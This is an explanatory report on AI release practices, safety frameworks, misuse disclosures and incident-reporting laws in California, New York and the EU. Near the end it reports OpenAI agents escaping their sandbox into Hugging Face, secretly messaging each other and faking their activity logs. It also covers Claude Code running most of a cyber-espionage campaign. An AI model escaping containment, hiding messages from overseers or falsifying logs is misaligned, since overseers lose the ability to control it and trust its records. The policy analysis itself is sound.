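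The first reason is stronger. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained one and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. He admitted in *Addendum* that he had made several mistakes in measuring its quality. The delay therefore depended on every capable group choosing to cooperate, and one pair of students could end it. OpenAI had also made copying easier by publishing its method and the smaller models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable. They asked laboratories to tell each other more about unpublished work, because OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far the replications had got.

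Larger models from other developers were public by November, but OpenAI still released the full GPT-2, partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, had told MIT Technology Review in August that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Developers can still train models on OpenWebText, the students' rebuilt data set, which attracted new interest once chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

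### From downloads to hosted access

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its next and much larger model, rather than releasing them in stages. In June 2020 it offered access through an API, its first commercial product. Developers applied, joined a waiting list and, once approved, sent their requests to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said it was starting with a private test group because it could not foresee everything people would do with the model. It said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

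OpenAI then widened access in steps by admitting more users rather than by releasing larger models. By September 2020 it had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020) and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021 more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 to produce 4.5 billion words a day. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, which it credited to its progress with safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Because OpenAI was also selling access, it had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights private in 2020 and to admit more customers in 2021. It is not possible to tell from the order of events which reasons mattered more.

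Companies also released image generators in stages. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small group in April 2022 and ended its waiting list that September. The same year, a leak of Stable Diffusion's weights cut short Stability AI's staged release.

The researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022), which argued that AI software is a tool people can use without having a copy, as well as information they can copy. A developer can therefore let people use a model's safe abilities while holding back the dangerous ones. To do this, the developer must restrict what users can do and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. The second task is very difficult when the software runs on a user's own computer, so Shevlane preferred cloud services. GPT-2's staged release did not solve this problem, because people downloaded each version.

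Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report while at OpenAI, considered all six levels of release in the 2023 paper on the gradient of release, including those outside the range that proponents of structured access recommend. Solaiman also noted that staged releases have no standard length. Serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years, so a pause chosen to suit a product launch may be too short for researchers to learn much.

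### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers, whom it approved case by case. This was more restrictive than GPT-2's public downloads but less restrictive than GPT-3's API. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, and CyberScoop reported that someone had asked Meta to add a download link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

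Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that each extra partner makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be 0.4% with four recipients, as in OpenAI's partnerships, and 63% with a thousand. Careful vetting lowers *p*, but a programme meant to serve researchers everywhere needs many recipients.

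A developer can shut out people who reach a hosted model without permission, such as the group that reached Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but Meta could not do this to people who had the leaked LLaMA files. Applicants it turned down after 3 March could download the same files elsewhere. In its commentary *Runaway LLaMA*, the education company DeepLearning.AI observed that conscientious researchers would keep respecting Meta's terms while bad actors used the leaked copy, though it expected wider access to do more good than harm.

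## 2023 to 2025: danger thresholds and the first public reports of misuse

OpenAI never specified how much misuse would have stopped it from releasing the full GPT-2. In 2023 AI companies began to set conditions for release in advance. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Such documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, list dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and commit the company to certain safeguards before it releases a model that has them. The frameworks were voluntary, but they later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

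### From a test result to a release decision

The frameworks differ in detail but share the same basic procedure.

1. The company tests what the model could do for an attacker, often using a version without its usual refusals.
2. It compares the results with a threshold, a written description of an ability that would be dangerous.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have a specified standard of safeguards in place.
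4. It then releases the model with those safeguards, gives it only to certain users, or holds it back until the safeguards are ready.

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In its first framework, OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and said it would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied.

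OpenAI replaced that rule on 15 April 2025 with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The new standard is not necessarily lower, because the first version rated models with their safeguards on and the second rates their abilities without them, so the same model could be "medium" under the old rule and "high" under the new one. A clearer concession, also reported by Fortune, was that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure, but objected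 that OpenAI had generally not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without a stated level of confidence, a company can meet the rule with weak safeguards.

Anthropic loosened its procedure in October 2024. It stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious. The change put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release a model with ordinary safeguards, but it made the outcome depend more on the company's judgement. At the same time, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The second lapse is potentially more serious, because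 a poorly prompted model looks safer than it is. Anthropic judged that neither had created more than minimal risk.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, its baseline. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

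Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives some of the biological results Anthropic published with the models. The virology scores reflect up to five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
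| First long virology task | Below 50% reassuring; above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the internet-only group's 25%, but every participant made at least one critical error.

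Opus 4's 2.53× was below the 2.8× that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with such small groups, because an internet-only average of 22.5% instead of 25% would have raised the ratio to 2.8×. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5× in this trial, because a perfect score is only four times the internet-only group's 25%.

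The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, though its errors would have caused many users to fail. On the questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic calls written planning exercises a much weaker guide to real events, which also depend on materials, persistence and practical skill. Epoch AI found that most published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

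Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but could not rule it out. Anthropic called its decision precautionary, but it had less freedom than "precautionary" suggests, because its policy required the stronger safeguards for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It could act quickly because it had begun preparing after the launch of Sonnet 3.7, when it expected the next models to come close to the threshold.

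The ASL-3 deployment rules require a model to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests, generated artificial examples of each, and trained its safety classifiers on them. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors reviewed conversations afterwards. Anthropic also paid outside researchers for universal jailbreaks and aimed to block each new one within days or weeks. It did not try to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts, because the tasks it worried about take many steps and repeated help.

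Some legitimate scientists need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic therefore exempted users from certain classifiers if it already had a relationship with their organisation and had vetted the organisation's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the rules. It kept monitoring these users and could turn the classifiers back on.

The security half of ASL-3 protects the weights. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights take up so much data, a low enough limit would make stealing them slow and easier to notice.

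These measures were not meant to stop sophisticated state hackers or the best-placed employees. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion for employees to cover all "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak than through insider theft. But one person who posts the weights online gives everyone unguarded access, as the LLaMA leak of 2023 showed.

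On 22 May Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The threshold therefore led Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards on a general release, with exemptions for a few vetted users, rather than to restrict the release. The same rules would have made an open-weight release very hard to justify, since Anthropic doubted that its safeguards could pass the required tests if outsiders had the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI applied its "high" biological safeguards without definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold.

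### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026, and the version of 8 July was still current in early December. Before the February rewrite, the policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes no unconditional promise to meet the second, stricter standard.

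Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has to pause. OpenAI's 2025 provision about rivals' models has the same weakness.

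In the new policy, Anthropic still makes conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models. It defines these by how far AI has automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic has therefore bound itself mainly in cases where it would lose little by waiting. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

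Other commitments are firmer. Anthropic will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They need approval from the board and a separate trust if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. An outside reviewer must see the full report if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

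Models reach that threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a comparable cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. On 5 November 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic had written the day before that it did not think its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it. The statements are compatible, but they show how much discretion the company has in deciding when its own rule applies.

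On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay, but reports differed on what the company had delayed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, described a delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of the next model, from November to January. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as a start towards the legislation he proposed in the essay.

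OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework and added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its pre-release tests a year earlier, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to outsiders.

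### Public reports of misuse

Companies can check the predictions they make from pre-release tests by looking for misuse among their users. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reported that five hacking groups linked to governments had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, fix errors in code and draft material for phishing. Two of the groups were Chinese, one was Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. OpenAI closed their accounts and concluded that GPT-4 gave such attackers only limited help beyond what they could get from other tools.

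OpenAI and Microsoft named the groups and described the kinds of requests they made, but did not publish the number of accounts, the dates of discovery or the full conversations. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the misuse was as minor as OpenAI thought, or how long it had lasted. Microsoft also promised to alert other AI providers when it found such groups using their services, so some companies would learn of misuse before the public did.

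OpenAI's next report, in May 2024, covered five covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated them on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. By October, OpenAI had counted more than 20 disrupted operations since the start of the year. It shared technical details with other companies in the industry. The reports included only cases that OpenAI had detected and chosen to publish, so the totals cannot show how common misuse was.

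Anthropic's 2025 reports described more serious harm. On 27 August it disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The same report covered North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies, and a ransomware seller who depended on Claude to write the code. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave technical details of the extortion case to the authorities. It did not name the 17 organisations, which protected them from further embarrassment but meant their customers had to rely on them for a warning.

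### The espionage campaign of November 2025

On 13 November Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic gave only approximate dates for most of its response.

| Step | Date | Days since detection |
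| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic detects suspicious activity | Mid-September 2025 | 0 |
| It bans accounts as it identifies them | Over the next ten days | Up to about 10 |
| It notifies affected organisations "as appropriate" and works with the authorities | Over the same ten days | Up to about 10 |
| It publishes its findings | 13 November 2025 | About 59 |

According to Anthropic, the organisations in danger learned of it weeks before the public did, which gave them time to look for intruders before the news drew attention to them. But the phrase "as appropriate" leaves it unclear whether all of them were warned.

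The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, from surveying the targets to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic's estimate does not account for how difficult each part of the work was, and the few human decisions may have mattered most. Even so, the finding was far more serious than OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4 only 21 months earlier.

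Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses and files an intruder used, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, thought existing defences would probably detect the widely available tools the attackers had used. He took the missing indicators as a sign that Anthropic did not want people to point this out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those behind such studies of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence.

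Anthropic partly answered the first complaint in its report, where it said it had notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations. That was probably enough for the known targets, but it did not help any victim that Anthropic had failed to identify, and independent researchers still could not test the attribution to China or the 80–90% figure. Publishing indicators would also have shown the attackers which of their tools and servers Anthropic had found, but by November the group already knew it had lost its accounts.

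Anthropic also had to correct its announcement the day after publishing it. It had written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, but they had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The error gave sceptics another reason to ask for the underlying data. The report still influenced lawmakers, and within two weeks a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Amodei to testify about the campaign. Anthropic kept publishing such reports. The online threat catalogue Malpedia links one numbered group to its November 2025 report and 37 to its September 2026 report.

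### The intrusion that OpenAI kept private

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but did not tell the FBI or the public. The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024, citing two people who knew about it.

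According to the newspaper, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security.

The first reason is partly persuasive, since no customer needed to change a password or watch an account. The second depended on OpenAI being right about who the hacker was, and the FBI might have had evidence that the company lacked. A warning could also have prompted other AI developers to check their own internal forums.

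After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, officially for leaking information. He called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal and disputed his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

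By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had already published two reports about other people's misuse of its models. Those reports covered misuse that OpenAI had caught, whereas the forum intrusion was a failure of its own security. No law then set a deadline for disclosing such an intrusion, although some AI developers now face one. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected was based in China had emailed malicious software to its employees. It said the attack had failed.

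## 2025 and 2026: laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents

AI developers got their first legal deadlines for reporting incidents in 2025 and 2026. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year later. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws. Neither the California nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to report the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum, because the hacker injured nobody and never reached the model weights.

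### Where the rules came from

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 in September 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the bill would have required leading developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state.

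New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to change it. Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the changes bring the law into line with California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is still much shorter than California's.

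The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that refuse, as Meta did in July 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

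| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Similar developers, for models developed or operated in New York; universities are exempt | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
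| What counts | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe; also some deception by a model | Nearly the same list | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
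| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, as in California | No separate rule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU deadlines are shortest for damage that spreads quickly. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that studies AI policy. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of harm.

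In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty under SB 53, and only from a "large" developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under the law for failing to do so. The maximum is also low for large developers. One with $10 billion in revenue would risk up to $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, for one unreported incident in California, and up to $300 million, or 3%, in the EU.

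### What counts as an incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the theft or alteration of the weights, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
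4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York uses the same definition.

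Under this list, a company has no duty to tell California about a theft of weights until a person is injured as a result. This is true even if the thief posts the weights of the company's most dangerous model online. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, in which property damage is enough, but that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

The list doesn't include unauthorised use of a hosted model. A person who logs in with a borrowed or stolen account sends requests to the model without accessing its weights. Even if that person uses the model to hurt someone, the developer doesn't have to report it unless the harm reaches the scale of a catastrophe.

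New York almost adopted a broader rule. Under the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, developers would have had to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model", theft of weights, and critical failure of their controls, which might have included a universal jailbreak. Each was reportable only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced this list before it took effect, so a jailbreak that causes no harm is not reportable in either state, however many dangerous requests it unblocks.

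The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but the harm can be indirect and much smaller than California's catastrophes. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. A developer that has signed the code must report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has used them. If an outsider only used a hosted model, the same rule applies if the breach was serious enough, and the developer makes the first judgement about that. A harmless jailbreak would probably not have to be reported.

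After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A simple explanation is that three of the law's four kinds of incident require injury or catastrophe, and the break-in had caused neither. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained this partly by stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception, and only in tests meant to provoke it, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

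It is harder to tell whether the deception provision applies. Later in August, outside investigators from METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception of the developer, so the answer would depend on whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, but Cal OES kept its position in September, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all security breaches at AI companies.

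OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is consistent with the code, which includes cyberattacks. The mandatory rules in OpenAI's home state did not cover the break-in.

### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee incorrectly described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would be stricter.

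Because injury is part of the definition, a company may discover an incident long after it discovers the intrusion. Suppose a company finds on 1 March that somebody has copied its weights, and learns on 1 July that a person was hurt as a result. Its report is due on 16 July, 137 days after it found the theft. The 24-hour rule would not require a report in the meantime, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can trigger either deadline before any harm has occurred.

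Published descriptions differ on when New York's 72-hour reporting period begins. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) wrote in January that the deadline rests on a "reasonable belief" standard, but in the clauses reproduced by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the period runs from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a slow investigation postpones the deadline, because the developer itself makes the determination. Under a "reasonable belief" standard, a regulator could use the company's records to judge when it knew enough to believe that an incident had occurred.

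The EU code's reporting deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, which should lead to earlier reports than a requirement for proof would.

### One incident under all three laws

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer has signed the EU code and offers a powerful hosted model only to approved organisations. From 1 to 14 February 2027, outsiders use the model through a contractor's account. On 15 February, a journalist emails the company to ask about it. The company confirms the story from its records the same day but knows of no harm.

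It does not have to report the incident to California or New York, because the outsiders did not reach the weights, nobody was injured, and the model did not deceive its developer. The journalist could report it to California through the confidential public portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from anyone else.

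For the EU, the company has to decide whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, its first report is due by 20 February. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If it resolves the incident by 1 March, the final report is due by 30 April. If it decides that the breach was minor, it files no report.

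None of the three laws requires the company to answer the journalist, but SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the model is dangerous enough for unauthorised use to matter, the company risks a penalty for falsely saying that no unauthorised person has ever used it, even though it did not have to report the event.

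The developer's own safety framework may create a further duty. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so if the developer promised in its framework to keep the model from unvetted users, the lapse could itself be a violation. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

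Now suppose that on 1 March investigators learn that the outsiders used the model's expert-level help to make a biological weapon, which has seriously injured 60 people. This counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. The company must report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The EU deadline is also 16 March, or 11 March if somebody has died. If more deaths are imminent, the company has until 2 March to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police. If the weapon had seriously injured 10 people instead of 60, the company would not have to report to either state, but its duty to the EU would be the same.

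Ordinary data-breach laws could also apply if the outsiders saw customers' personal information, but the notices would not include what the outsiders had asked the model to do.

### Reporting to the government in confidence

Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public-records law. The agency or the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. EU officials must also protect confidential information in the reports they receive. New York modelled its rules on California's, so reports there will probably get similar protection. The restrictions apply to officials, so a developer can publish its own account at any time.

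California's legislators justified the exemption by saying that publishing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason when a report describes a jailbreak that still works or a way to access the model's weights that the company has not yet blocked. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to be honest when it fears for its share price or its next contract. GovAI wants governments to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

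Kesari concludes that notifying expert bodies of data breaches helps, which offers some support for confidential reporting to regulators. But a regulator can help only if it has the skill and power to act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that Cal OES has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that both Cal OES and the attorney general need access to specialised expertise. Keeping a report from the public brings fewer benefits if the recipient can do little with it.

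Secrecy also makes the law harder to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has left out an incident unless they can see which ones it has reported. GovAI found that the public had learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. None of these channels depends on the mandatory reports.

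SB 53 requires no public count of incidents before 1 January 2027. From that date, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A published total of zero would be hard to interpret, because SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that a company could have several serious breaches and correctly report none of them.

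Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries cover the setting in which OpenAI's agents escaped, but they describe risks, so they are a poor substitute for prompt reports of actual incidents.

### Attempts to widen the rules

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 24 August). In September, GovAI proposed that mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommended independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, and a duty to share lessons with the industry. The EU system does not require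 outside investigations, and developers do not have to share lessons with the industry.

Including near misses would close the gap in the stolen-weights example, where California receives no report until someone is hurt. It would also produce many more reports, and an agency that needs more expertise to judge a handful of serious reports could easily miss the important ones among hundreds of minor ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the design choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

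California's legislature turned to auditing first, with two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a system of state-recognised AI auditors and independent verification organisations (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). On 18 November, Newsom's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the definition in SB 53 has not changed. California's attorney general did not need an incident report to investigate the break-in, and the state sued OpenAI over it in November.

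Some critics think the laws cover too few developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to a new regulation in New York, calls for independent reporting on open models and AI agents as well. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A reporting duty on the largest developers would do little to reveal such an attack, because nobody running a downloaded model has to tell its developer anything.

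The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. In October a White House task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a Defense Department official, in charge of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

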